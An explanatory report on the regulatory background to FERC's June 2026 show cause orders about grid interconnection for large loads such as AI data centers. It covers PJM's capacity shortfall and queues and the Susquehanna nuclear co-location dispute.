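# What led to FERC's June 2026 orders on connecting AI data centers to the grid

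## How large electricity users connect to the grid, and who makes the rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the US agency that regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. On June 18, 2026, it told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other very large electricity users. FERC gave the operators, and the companies that own the power lines in their regions, 60 days to respond. The six "show cause" orders opened legal proceedings but did not themselves change any rules.

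Power plants have had a standard federal procedure for connecting to the grid since 2003, but data centers have had nothing like it, for reasons that go back to how Congress divided authority over the electricity business in 1935.

### From the power plant to the data center

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines deliver it to most homes and businesses. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service report (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), puts transmission at above 100 kilovolts, but the boundary varies. California's three main private utilities set it at 60, 69 and 115 kilovolts, according to the Berkeley Lab study *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026).

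Ordinary customers get their electricity through distribution lines. A big data center could overload one of these lines, so sites that draw more than about 20 megawatts typically connect directly to the transmission system, according to *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, an explainer from the clean-energy nonprofit RMI. The industry calls such a site a "large load", where "load" means anything that draws power from the grid.

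A megawatt, or a million watts, measures how fast a site uses electricity at a given moment. Utilities size their equipment for the few hours a year when demand peaks, mostly the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights, so a data center's megawatts at those hours matter more to a grid planner than its yearly total. According to figures collected by Lawson and colleagues, computing equipment uses roughly half of the power, and cooling typically takes another 40%. US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption, an average draw of about 22,000 megawatts. A single campus drawing 1,000 megawatts around the clock would raise that average by more than 4%. Such customers can use as much power as a conventional power plant produces, or more, which is the central argument for new procedures in *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026) from ESIG,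 a nonprofit group of grid engineers.

### Where federal authority stops

Section 201 of the Federal Power Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* (2021), gives FERC authority over "the transmission of electric energy in interstate commerce" and over wholesale sales, meaning sales "to any person for resale". With some exceptions, it leaves power plants and local distribution lines to the states, which also regulate retail sales, meaning sales to the people and businesses that use the electricity. States decide where power plants may go. For the most part, they also decide where transmission lines go, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legal Framework of the Federal Power Act* (2020), though FERC regulates the rates for using them.

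Most transactions fall clearly under either state or federal authority. A household buys power at retail over a distribution line, and its state utility commission oversees the price. When a town utility buys power from a plant two states away to resell to its residents, FERC oversees the transaction because it is a wholesale purchase over interstate lines.

Jurisdiction is less clear when a data center connects to a high-voltage line. The line is part of the interstate transmission system, so service over it is a federal matter. But the data center consumes the power it buys, which makes the purchase a retail one, whatever its size. The law firm Pillsbury notes that steel mills and refineries have long counted as retail customers under state oversight for this reason. Section 201 has no specific provision for the connection itself, which involves an engineering study, new equipment and the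 question of who pays.

The contracts have the same two layers. The data center usually signs up with its local utility on terms that the state regulates, and the utility takes transmission service for all its customers together on terms that FERC regulates. This is why FERC's documents refer to "transmission service to Eligible Customers on behalf of large loads". The eligible customer is normally the utility, and the large load is the data center. In states with retail competition, however, a large user may be able to take transmission service directly, Kahrl and Frick explain. Thirteen states have fully competitive retail markets.

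### Grid operators, tariffs and the two ways to change one

In much of the country the utilities that own transmission lines have handed the running of them to a grid operator, formally a regional transmission organization or independent system operator. The operator manages the transmission system and the power market across many utilities' territories. The utilities keep the lines, and in this role go by the name of transmission owners. FERC encouraged the arrangement in 1999 with its Order No. 2000, and it now regulates six operators:

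- PJM, the largest, which serves more than 65 million people in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia
- the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO)
- the Southwest Power Pool (SPP)
- the California Independent System Operator (CAISO)
- ISO New England (ISO-NE)
- the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO)

Most of Texas has its own operator, ERCOT, which is outside FERC's authority because its grid does not exchange electricity with neighboring states. Much of the Northwest, Southwest and Southeast has no regional operator.

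Each operator has a tariff on file with FERC, a rulebook that sets the rates, terms and conditions of service, including who may apply for what, how the operator studies an application and how it divides the cost of new equipment. If the tariff sets no deadline for a study, a customer whose study runs late has little basis for objecting.

The law requires everything in a tariff to be "just and reasonable" and free of undue discrimination, and it provides two routes for changing a tariff. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, the utility or grid operator files the change it wants, normally with 60 days' notice (U.S. Code, 2011). It must prove that the result would be just and reasonable, according to Resources for the Future's *FERC 101*. FERC cannot reject the proposal solely because a better alternative exists.

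Section 206 is for challenging a rule already in force. FERC can open the case itself, or someone can file a complaint. Under the U.S. Code, whichever brings the challenge, "the Commission or the complainant," must prove that the existing rule is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. If the challenge succeeds, FERC can impose a replacement rule by order. It can also order refunds, generally for up to fifteen months from a date it sets when the case begins.

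A show cause order starts a proceeding under section 206. FERC makes a preliminary finding that a tariff appears unlawful and tells the operator either to explain why the tariff is lawful or to propose a change that would fix it. The operator can still file its own change under section 205. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the June order addressed to PJM, "strongly encourage[s]" it to do so. The advantage for an operator is that it drafts the new rule itself instead of having to accept FERC's draft.

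### A federal procedure for power plants

FERC's rules for connecting power plants grew out of concerns about competition. Utilities that owned both plants and transmission lines could refuse to carry a rival's electricity. In 1996 FERC found this unduly discriminatory and issued Order No. 888, which required utilities to separate their generation and transmission services and to carry other companies' power on nondiscriminatory terms. This principle is called open access.

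A power plant must connect to the grid before it can benefit from open access. In July 2003, FERC issued Order No. 2003, which set one standard connection procedure and one standard agreement for plants larger than 20 megawatts. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025) recounts FERC's reasons: developers and utilities were having long technical disputes over feasibility and cost, FERC had been settling them case by case, and delays favored utilities that owned competing plants. FERC revised the procedure twenty years later in Order No. 2023, under which operators study plants in groups, developers put down larger deposits, and late studies carry penalties.

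The federal procedure also lets a plant developer choose among types of service. The developer can pay for all the upgrades needed for firm service, which the grid operator cuts only in emergencies, or accept "as available" service, which costs less and may be quicker to connect. It can also start early and accept interruptions until the upgrades are finished, or use spare capacity at an existing connection. Large loads, by contrast, have generally had only firm service, according to Kahrl and Frick. A data center willing to switch to its own generators on the afternoons when the grid was most strained had no standard way to connect sooner in return.

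### Local procedures for everyone else

Historically, customers that consume the power themselves applied to the local utility for a connection and followed whatever procedure it had. Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote in an October 2025 letter that FERC "has not exerted jurisdiction over load interconnections", which is largely accurate for these customers but slightly too strong as a general statement. In its June 2026 order to PJM, FERC cites Pacific Gas and Electric cases from 2004 and 2006 in which it did exercise authority over the connection of wholesale customers.

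FERC had stayed out of this area partly by choice. Order No. 888 did not cover transmission in ordinary retail sales, where the customer pays one price for power and delivery. When the Supreme Court reviewed the order in *New York v. FERC* (2002), it held that FERC's authority over interstate transmission does not depend on whether the buyer is a reseller or a consumer. But it also accepted FERC's decision not to regulate transmission in those combined sales, without deciding whether FERC could have done so. The arguments over the Energy Secretary's request for a national rule start from that unresolved question.

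For a long time, nobody had much reason to clarify who had authority over these connections. Electricity demand grew slowly and fairly evenly across regions, so the unclear authority did little harm, according to ESIG. Utilities also had little motive to delay a new factory, which would buy their power, whereas those that owned power plants had a motive to delay a competitor's plant.

The incentives may no longer align so well. Utility Dive (2026) reported in August 2026 that the developer PowerHouse Hillwood had accused the Illinois utility ComEd, in a dispute at FERC, of using monopoly power to stop a planned data center. An accusation is weak evidence, but this one resembles the complaints that led to open access for power plants.

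As a result, some utilities have formal procedures for large loads and others improvise. Kahrl and Frick found in a 2026 survey that only three grid operators, ERCOT, NYISO and SPP, had a procedure for large loads, and their size thresholds differed. NYISO's procedure applied above 10 megawatts on lines of 115 kilovolts or more, SPP's started at 50 megawatts on lines above 69 kilovolts, and ERCOT's started at 75 megawatts. A 30-megawatt data center on a 138-kilovolt line would therefore go through the operator's large-load procedure in New York but fall below the threshold in Oklahoma or Texas.

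### What happens to a request

The steps are similar in most places. The developer tells the local utility where it wants to build, how many megawatts it needs, at what voltage and by when. If the site needs more power than the distribution system can deliver, the developer and the utility submit a formal request to the transmission owner. The transmission owner leads the work and coordinates with the grid operator where there is one. Some transmission owners charge a study fee at this point.

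Three studies follow, each more detailed and usually more expensive than the last. According to RMI, the feasibility study relies on engineering judgment and gives a rough cost and schedule. In the system impact study, the most important of the three, engineers add the data center to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours most likely to cause trouble, such as the summer and winter peaks. If a line overloads or the voltage drifts outside reliability standards, they work out what new equipment would fix the problem. The facilities study then produces construction plans and firmer prices for that equipment.

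If the developer still wants to go ahead, it signs a connection agreement and often posts substantial financial security. The site can draw power only after construction and testing. American Transmission Company, a Midwestern transmission owner, allows 6 to 18 months for planning and studies and another 18 to 60 months for any construction that involves extending a line, according to Kahrl and Frick. On those figures, construction usually takes longer than planning and studies, so a faster study procedure would have a limited effect.

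The studies identify two kinds of equipment, and who pays depends on the kind. Customer facilities, such as a short line and a transformer, link the data center to the nearest substation, and the data center typically pays for all of them. Network upgrades, such as a thicker wire on an existing line or a new line or substation, strengthen the shared grid so that it can carry the extra power, and they can be far from the site. Because other customers also use these upgrades, regulators have usually spread the cost among them.

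In PJM, who pays for network upgrades can depend on whether a power plant or a data center needs them. A power plant developer pays the full cost of upgrades that would not have been necessary without its request, minus any benefits they bring. According to FERC's order, when an established utility serves a data center, the transmission owner usually puts the upgrades into its own local plan, PJM checks only that they do not harm the wider system, and all transmission customers in that owner's zone share the cost.

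The zone's customers pay through network transmission service, the standard firm service that lets a utility use the whole grid to bring power to its customers. Each transmission owner calculates a rate from the yearly cost of its lines, and each utility pays that rate multiplied by its demand at the peak.

Suppose, for example, that a zone's lines cost $950 million a year and its peak demand is 9,500 megawatts, so the rate is $100,000 per megawatt. A new 500-megawatt data center needs upgrades that cost $50 million a year. The total becomes $1 billion, spread over 10,000 megawatts, so the rate stays the same. Everyone's rate would fall if the upgrades cost less and rise if they cost more. But if the owner of the lines builds the upgrades and the data center never opens, the remaining customers pay about $105,000 per megawatt for equipment they did not need.

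Usually nobody checks during these steps whether the region has enough power plants to serve the new user. That is left to the power markets or the utility's long-range planning, and any new plant has to go through its own connection queue.

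## The backlog in PJM, the largest grid region

"Backlog" often refers to three different problems in PJM. Utilities take a long time to study and connect new data centers, PJM takes a long time to study new power plants, and the region has secured less generating capacity than it expects to need. Fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, if utilities connected data centers faster, the region would run short of power sooner.

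### How long a data center waits

Each transmission owner in PJM has its own study process for new loads, and some are still formalizing theirs. In December 2025, for instance, Delmarva Power proposed an application process for customers of 50 megawatts or more. PJM also runs its own studies, but its tariff has no specific study rules for large loads, as FERC pointed out in its June order.

This makes waiting times hard to measure. PJM has no regional queue for data centers from which to calculate an average wait. FERC cites two commenters, Constellation and the International Energy Credit Association, who say that large loads in PJM face significant delays, but it doesn't give the length of those delays in months. Constellation has an interest in the matter because it owns nuclear plants and wants to sell their output to data centers.

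As a rough guide, American Transmission Company's timetable shows planning, studies and construction taking a total of two to six and a half years for a site that needs a line extension. But that company operates outside PJM, and a site next to a substation with spare capacity could presumably connect much sooner.

A large user that takes transmission service in its own name, instead of through a utility, files its request with PJM. If it wants long-term firm service and PJM decides the request needs a study, the request joins the same queue as proposed power plants.

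### The queue for power plants

Until 2023, PJM studied power plants one at a time, in the order developers applied. When a developer dropped out, PJM often had to redo the studies for projects later in the queue, because those studies had assumed that the canceled plant and its grid upgrades would exist. On July 10, 2023, PJM began switching to studying projects in batches, called "cycles", according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026). Each cycle has three rounds of study, and in each round developers must decide whether to continue or withdraw.

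The changeover has been slow. PJM put requests from April 2018 to September 2021 through a transitional process, and it expects to finish negotiating the last of the resulting connection agreements on February 26, 2027. A developer that applied in September 2021 could have waited almost five and a half years for an agreement before building anything. PJM did not start the first regular cycle, for requests made since October 2021, until April 2026. More than 800 generation projects applied, according to PJM's *Announcements & News Releases*.

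The nuclear company Oklo asked FERC to put a 750-megawatt project in Virginia back into PJM's current cycle, arguing that missing the cycle would delay the project by at least 18 months. FERC refused (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

Even a fast queue would not guarantee new power plants. In July 2025, PJM said that developers had yet to build more than 46,000 megawatts of projects it had already approved. In a statement quoted by the American Public Power Association, PJM attributed much of this to permitting, supply chains and changing project economics, which are outside its control. PJM has an obvious interest in that explanation, but with so much approved capacity unbuilt, slow studies are unlikely to be the whole problem. The 46,000-megawatt figure also overstates what the region would gain if developers built everything, because a solar farm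 contributes much less than its full rating on a winter evening.

### Thirty-two gigawatts by 2030

In August 2025, PJM was forecasting that its peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of them. In January 2026, it improved its forecasting methods and lowered its forecast for the 2030 peak by 0.875 gigawatts, less than 3% of the expected growth. It still projected significant growth over the next twenty years.

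Some utilities expect even bigger increases relative to their size. In comments that FERC cites, AES Ohio forecast more than 6.3 gigawatts of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak. Exelon said that data center demand at its Chicago-area utility, ComEd, had grown by 27% a year through June 2025, fast enough to double in about three years. ComEd also told PJM to expect another 11 gigawatts by 2040, 6 gigawatts more than it had predicted a year earlier.

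Buckeye, an Ohio electric cooperative, told FERC that roughly 10 gigawatts of growth in the Dominion zone, which includes northern Virginia's cluster of data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. It complained that other customers end up paying for data centers' infrastructure. Some utilities try to limit this problem through their agreements with data centers.

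Utilities earn a regulated return on the lines they build, so AES and Exelon benefit from high forecasts, while Buckeye wants a smaller bill. ComEd's 27% figure deserves the most weight because it describes growth that had already happened.

### Requests that may never become data centers

PJM builds its forecast partly from reports in which utilities list the large customers they expect. The utilities base these reports on the requests they receive, many of which never lead to a data center.

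A company that wants to build one 300-megawatt data center may apply to three utilities because it does not know which could connect it soonest. If each utility reports the project and nobody spots the duplicates, PJM's forecast rises by 900 megawatts. Other requests come from developers who have land but no tenant and want a place in line in case they find one. Where applying costs little, they risk almost nothing by doing so. Long waits encourage these early requests, because a developer who holds off until a project is certain falls further behind. The extra requests then slow the studies for everyone.

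PJM uses the forecast to decide how much generating capacity the region must buy, and utilities use their own forecasts to decide which lines to build. If the data centers do not come, other customers pay for the excess.

How much capacity PJM buys can depend heavily on these reports. In the fall of 2026, PJM was planning a special purchase of capacity, with an initial target of 6,800 megawatts. After utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

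The target measured the gap between the capacity PJM needed and the capacity it had. The reduction of 6,170 megawatts removed most of that gap, but it was only about 4% of the roughly 156,000 megawatts PJM needed in total, and a forecast can easily be off by that much. The reduction therefore does not show that nine-tenths of the data centers were imaginary. The figures also do not separate duplicate requests from projects that developers postponed or canceled.

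### How PJM buys capacity

Power plants in PJM are paid for the electricity they sell and, separately, for promising to be available when the region needs them. This promised availability is called "capacity". PJM buys it through auctions, each covering one "delivery year" from June to May.

PJM starts from its forecast of peak demand and adds a reserve, aiming for a system that runs short on about one day in ten years. It then discounts each plant's capacity for the chance that the plant will be unavailable at a critical hour. If PJM rates a technology at 60%, a 100-megawatt plant of that kind can sell 60 megawatts of "unforced capacity". Owners name their prices, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until they meet a demand curve set in advance. Every plant it accepts in an area gets the same price. The companies that supply electricity to customers pay for the capacity. Some utilities arrange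 their own capacity outside the auction.

PJM is supposed to hold each auction three years before the delivery year begins, so that developers have time to respond to a high price. But it had fallen behind schedule and held the December 2025 auction less than 18 months ahead, which is too little time for almost anyone to build a large power plant.

| Auction | Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Result for the region |
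|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $269.92 | Requirement met |
| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329.17 (at the cap) | Requirement met |
| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333.44 (at the cap) | 6,623 megawatts short, later revised to 6,517 |
| July 2026 | 2028/29 | About $325 (at the cap) | 6,831 megawatts short |

The July 2024 auction price was already much higher than the previous one. PJM (2024) attributed the jump mainly to power plant retirements, along with rising demand and changes to the market rules, so data centers were at most part of the cause. By July 2025, demand was growing faster than supply. PJM (2025) secured 134,311 megawatts in that month's auction. New and expanded plants added nearly 2,700 megawatts, but forecast peak demand had risen by more than 5,400, according to PJM's annual report.

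The December 2025 auction was the last before FERC's June orders. PJM (2025) announced that it had secured 134,479 megawatts and fallen short of its reliability standard for the first time since the auctions began in 2007. Press accounts such as Southern Maryland Chronicle's *PJM Capacity Auction Signals Higher Electricity Costs in 2026* (2025) gave the shortfall as 6,623 megawatts, which FERC rounds to 6.6 gigawatts. PJM later put it at 6,517 megawatts, which is 106 lower. PJM probably corrected the amount of capacity sold, since a later total for the same auction is 106 megawatts higher.

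Even with this shortfall, PJM had a reserve margin of 14.4%, so planned supply exceeded the expected peak. But the margin was below PJM's own standard, so an unusually hot week or a run of breakdowns would be more likely to lead to cutoffs.

At $333.44 per megawatt-day, capacity for a 500-megawatt data center costs about $61 million a year, not counting the reserve. PJM bought about $16.4 billion of capacity in the December auction. If the price had stayed at $269.92, the same capacity would have cost about $3.1 billion less. Customers across the region share that increase, including those whose demand has not changed.

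From July 2025 onward the price stayed at or near $330 because FERC had approved a cap, even though the region went from having enough capacity to being almost 7 gigawatts short. In April 2026 FERC extended the cap to two more auctions. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) warns that such a cap can reduce investment and therefore supply. But developers who must wait several years in the connection queue cannot respond quickly to a higher price, and until they get through, most of the extra money would go to existing plants.

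The July 2026 auction came too late to influence the June orders, but PJM was still short of capacity after securing 138,318 megawatts (PJM, 2026). Only 525 megawatts came from new plants and expansions, according to the American Public Power Association. Gas capacity rose by more than ten times that amount, largely because PJM gave gas plants a higher reliability rating.

### The Board looks for a plan

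On August 8, 2025, the chair of PJM's Board, David Mills, sent members a letter about a "Critical Issue Fast Path" for large loads. The fast path is a shortened version of PJM's usual process for changing its rules. PJM's members, which include utilities, power plant owners and large customers, often have conflicting interests. They propose solutions and vote on them, but the votes are advisory and the Board decides.

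The process ended with a special meeting on November 19, 2025, but no proposal had enough support to become a formal recommendation. PJM's independent market monitor had suggested a queue that would have kept large loads from starting up until the region had enough generation and transmission for them. Six days after the meeting, the monitor filed a complaint at FERC to establish that PJM could refuse such loads. FERC denied the complaint, according to RTO Insider.

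The Board announced a different approach on January 16, 2026. It would let data centers connect and then manage the shortage. Developers could volunteer to bring new generation to match their demand, and PJM would give new power plants a faster route through its studies. In some circumstances, large loads that brought no generation would have to cut their use before other customers. PJM would also start work on a "reliability backstop", a special purchase of capacity to fill the gap left by the ordinary auctions. The Board promised to define large loads, improve forecasts and review how PJM's markets reward investment. It also asked for views on extending the price limits.

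The same day, governors from all 13 PJM states met with the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and issued a joint statement of principles. They wanted PJM to hold the backstop auction by September 2026 and guarantee prices for 15 years. A 15-year guarantee would make a new gas plant much easier to finance, because the plant runs for decades and the ordinary auction fixes a price for only one year.

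The statement called for charging the cost to companies that supply new data centers, unless those data centers had obtained their own new capacity or agreed to reduce their use when necessary. It also called for two more auctions with price limits, better forecasts, faster studies of power plants and a long-term reform of the capacity market. These other requests largely overlapped with the Board's decision. The White House and the governors could not change PJM's tariff themselves, but PJM adopted September as its goal for the purchase.

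The longer-term review produced a paper in May 2026 with three possible directions. PJM could keep its capacity market but require suppliers to cover most of their demand with long-term contracts. It could let parts of the region choose different reliability standards, with some accepting a higher risk of cutoffs than others. Or it could rely less on capacity payments and let the price of electricity itself rise more when supply is short. PJM expects to file a proposal in 2027, too late to help with the shortages it was already facing.

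### A faster track for up to twenty power plants

The expedited track for generators moved more quickly. PJM filed it under section 205 in February 2026, and FERC accepted it on June 9. PJM can take up to ten projects a year until the end of 2027. Each project must be able to supply at least 250 megawatts of unforced capacity and have a commitment from the state to support faster siting. PJM expects developers to have a connection agreement about ten months after they submit a complete request.

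PJM had already made one exception to its queue. In early 2025 it invited power plants that could help with reliability to join a batch of projects it was already studying. It chose 51 of the 89 eligible projects, with a combined rating of 11.8 gigawatts. Unlike that one-time invitation, the new track runs outside the regular cycles.

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro was among those worried that ten projects a year would be too few to matter. Twenty projects of the minimum size would provide 5 gigawatts, less than the December shortfall, although some could be much larger. The power company Vistra argued that PJM had not explained which near-term need the track would meet, or how it would get plants into the next few auctions. This objection is reasonable, because a developer that applied when the track opened at the end of July 2026 would get its agreement around the end of May 2027, just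 before the start of the delivery year with the 6.6-gigawatt shortfall.

Other critics called the 250-megawatt minimum arbitrary. PJM said it was a compromise between 100 and 500 megawatts, meant to make good use of its limited engineering staff. It conceded that some renewable projects were unlikely to qualify, but said that several large batteries in its queue would. FERC found PJM's proposal just and reasonable, which was all that section 205 required.

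PJM pointed to similar tracks that FERC had accepted for MISO and SPP in 2025, so the shortage of new generation was not unique to PJM. But PJM had no procedure for studying large loads, while NYISO already had one and FERC had accepted a new one from SPP in January 2026. Two groups that promote transmission technology told FERC that PJM could host as much as 70% of future US data center development. That estimate may be too high, but PJM had more at stake than most regions.

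Nine days after accepting the generator track, FERC issued its show cause order to PJM. FERC called PJM's efforts encouraging but noted that PJM had not yet proposed tariff changes for large loads located away from power plants. More than ten months had passed since the Board's letter. FERC wrote that it was acting to ensure that PJM's reforms would be "sufficiently timely and comprehensive". This is direct evidence that PJM's slow progress contributed to the order against it, though it does not explain why FERC sent orders to five other operators.

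### The plan to cut data centers' power first

FERC also gave PJM 30 days to report on how it would secure enough generation for large loads. The reply, PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026), described the status of the backstop purchase and the curtailment plan. Members and the market monitor had helped produce 24 proposals, 13 about the purchase and 11 about curtailment. A month after FERC's order, the Board was still choosing among them.

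When supplies are tight, PJM can pay some customers to reduce their use, which is called "demand response". Under the approach the Board had outlined in January, some large loads without enough new generation would have to cut back before PJM called on those customers. PJM argued that this would let every large load connect without making service less reliable for everyone else. Data center developers would also have a reason to pay for new power plants. The market monitor's queue would also have protected other customers, but data centers would have had to wait to connect.

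PJM planned to file the backstop proposal around the end of July and the curtailment plan a week later. FERC approved neither plan in full. In September, it approved only part of the backstop plan because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* that PJM postponed the auction, which it had planned to open for offers on September 30.

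On October 9, FERC rejected most of the curtailment plan, including an interim service for large loads and the rules for bringing "your own new capacity". According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, FERC said the plan intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. Marcellus Drilling News reported in *Strike Two* (2026) that FERC had kept two small pieces and that state authority was the main obstacle.

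The objection about state authority arises because data centers are usually retail customers, and states regulate retail service. A rule about which retail customers must cut their power use first comes close to setting the terms of that service, even if a federally regulated grid operator writes it to protect the transmission system.

The discrimination problem is harder to settle. Two customers could draw the same amount of power from the same line and be treated differently because one arrived later without its own power plant. PJM could reply that the newcomer caused the shortage, but an old factory that uses 100 megawatts contributes as much to the shortage as a new data center that uses the same amount.

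FERC was still open to flexible data centers, having asked PJM in June to consider transmission services for large loads that were "willing and able" to limit their use. A customer that chooses such a service can get something in return, such as an earlier connection. PJM's curtailment plan would have imposed limits on customers that had not chosen them. After FERC rejected the plan, compulsory cuts were largely up to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Because 13 states and the District of Columbia share PJM's grid, a state that spares its own data centers can leave its neighbors with more of the shortage.

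Large loads seem physically able to cut their use of grid power. On July 22, 2026, about 3,900 megawatts of them switched to backup generators after routine transmission disturbances, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026). They did so without being asked, and the sudden drop in demand caused worrying voltage swings. PJM wants data centers to reduce their use predictably and on instruction, as power plants already follow its orders.

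PJM had to use emergency procedures from October 12 to 14, days after FERC's decision. The weather was up to 20 degrees warmer than normal, at a time of year when many power plants and lines are out of service for maintenance. Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, told FERC that this would not have happened two or three years earlier. Data centers use almost as much power in October as in July, so their growth also makes it harder to shut plants down for repairs in the months that owners had relied on. In November, PJM filed a new proposal with FERC to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

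## Amazon's data center at the Susquehanna nuclear plant

A data center that connects directly to a power plant, an arrangement called co-location, may not have to wait for the local utility to strengthen the grid. The connection is "behind the meter", meaning on the plant's side of the meter that records what the plant sends to the grid. The data center therefore takes its share of the output before the rest reaches the transmission lines.

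The first major dispute over co-location in PJM concerned Amazon's data center at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in northeastern Pennsylvania. It reached FERC in June 2024, more than a year before PJM's Board opened its process for large loads.

### Why connect at a power plant

One attraction of building a data center next to a power plant is speed. A data center that takes all its power from the plant may need no upgrades to the shared grid. The developer can pay for a short private connection and build it without waiting for the utility.

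Co-location can also be cheaper, because a data center that isn't counted in a utility's peak demand pays nothing toward network transmission service. According to FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024), PJM's independent market monitor argued that the core benefit of the Susquehanna arrangement to the data center was avoiding regulation and the costs that come with it, such as transmission and distribution charges.

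The plant's owner gets a customer that commits to an agreed price for many years, instead of facing a new auction price each year. But power reserved for the data center cannot also count as capacity for the region, so the owner gives up capacity payments on it. At the July 2024 auction price, 480 megawatts of capacity would have earned about $47 million a year. A data center that pays no transmission charges can afford to pay more for the power itself, however, so the two companies can share the savings.

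### The deal and the request for more power

In March 2024, Talen Energy said it had agreed to sell a planned data center campus beside the plant to Amazon Web Services for $650 million, Utility Dive reported. Talen owns 90% of the plant, and an electric cooperative owns the rest. Talen would also supply the campus with power. Amazon planned a 960-megawatt data center there, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*. Amazon's minimum power purchases would rise in 120-megawatt steps over several years, with a cap of 480 megawatts, according to American Nuclear Society's *AEP, Exelon ask FERC to scrutinize Amazon/Talen data center deal*.

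The plant has two reactors of 1,260 megawatts each. The parties to its connection agreement are PJM, Talen's subsidiary Susquehanna Nuclear, and PPL Electric Utilities, which owns the local transmission lines. In 2023 they amended the agreement to allow up to 150 megawatts of data center load behind each reactor. Nobody objected, and FERC's staff approved the change without a vote by the commissioners. On June 3, 2024, PJM asked FERC to raise the total from 300 megawatts to 480.

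PJM had studied the increase and found that it would not materially affect the transmission system. Diverting more than 480 megawatts from the grid would have violated PJM's reliability tests, and Susquehanna would have needed upgrades first. The amendment also described changes that would let the plant send 960 megawatts to the data center once Susquehanna had resolved those violations.

### When a reactor trips

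Reactors sometimes "trip", or shut down automatically, when something goes wrong. The data center still needs power then, and it can draw that power from the grid through the lines that normally carry electricity out of the plant. PPL told FERC that, under the existing agreement, demand it had not been able to see could appear on its system without notice.

Something like this had already happened in November 2023, when one of the reactors had an unplanned outage and the data center drew power from the grid for several hours. Susquehanna had meant it to draw on the other reactor. The company said that it paid the normal charges, installed more equipment and worked out further safeguards with the local transmission owner. But the 2023 agreement had already required equipment to prevent this, so a promise to stay off the grid depended on the equipment working.

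The amended agreement set out in more detail what would happen after a trip. When the plant stopped supplying the data center, duplicate signals would open a circuit breaker, cutting the data center off from the grid and leaving it with only its own backup supply. The second reactor could take over, but not automatically, because Susquehanna had committed that reactor's capacity to the whole region. Susquehanna would first need permission from PJM, which could refuse if the region needed the power. Under some conditions, Susquehanna would also have to obtain replacement capacity. If the data center drew power from the grid anyway, Susquehanna would breach the agreement.

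Another provision stated that the data center was "not Network Load", so nobody would pay for network transmission service on its behalf. PJM called this a statement of fact because no customer had requested network service for the data center, but it kept the right to propose charges later.

### The $140 million estimate

Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), which own utilities in several PJM states, filed a protest on June 24, 2024, asking FERC to hold a hearing on the facts or reject the amendment. Neither owns the lines at Susquehanna, but both expected other companies to copy the arrangement. S&P Global quoted them as having "no objection to co-location per se" as long as the data center paid its fair share.

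They estimated that the arrangement would shift $58 million to $140 million a year in costs onto other customers. For the higher figure, their witnesses assumed a 480-megawatt data center that ran at an average of 98% of its maximum. They calculated what it would pay under one of PPL's retail rates, including transmission, distribution, taxes, PPL's surcharges and some of PJM's services. That comes to about $34 per megawatt-hour.

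Susquehanna replied that $140 million was what PPL would have earned by serving the data center. It said PPL had built nothing for the data center, so there were no new costs to shift. PPL itself thought the estimate was too high.

Susquehanna was right that co-location would not have raised other customers' bills by $140 million. The estimate compares co-location with an ordinary grid connection, under which the data center would help pay for existing lines. If it paid more than its upgrades cost, other customers' rates would fall, and co-location would deprive them of that saving. But the saving would almost certainly be less than $140 million, because the estimate includes taxes and PPL would have had to spend some of the money on serving the data center.

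Both sides changed their comparison when it suited them. Susquehanna compared co-location with having no data center when it discussed transmission, but when it discussed electricity prices, it assumed that Amazon would build the data center somewhere anyway, so taking power out of the market would make no difference. The market monitor, which opposed the amendment, warned that energy and capacity prices would rise if every nuclear plant in PJM made a similar deal. This is plausible if the data centers would otherwise not be built, but much less so if they would otherwise connect to the grid.

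The companies' positions also matched their interests. Utilities earn a return on the power lines they build, and a co-located data center needs fewer of them. Constellation, which has nuclear plants of its own, accused Exelon and AEP of trying to "monopolize data center interconnection", according to Utility Dive.

### Does a co-located data center use the grid?

In normal operation, Amazon's data center would have taken no energy from the grid. The plant can produce 2,520 megawatts and the data center would have used at most 480, so about 2,000 megawatts would still have gone to the grid. Constellation argued that if a relay disconnects the data center whenever the reactor supplying it fails, the data center cannot receive grid power and there are no costs to shift.

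But PJM also has to keep supply and demand in balance from moment to moment, and nuclear plants usually run at a steady output. If the data center suddenly used 100 megawatts less, the reactors would send 100 megawatts more to the grid, and other power plants would have to cut their output, then raise it when the data center's use rose again. A witness for Exelon and AEP raised this problem and added that the plant could not restart the system after a blackout or provide enough of the support that keeps voltage steady. Exelon and AEP said that if the arrangement did not use the grid, the plant and the data center should disconnect from it completely. The plant could not do that, because a nuclear plant needs electricity from outside.

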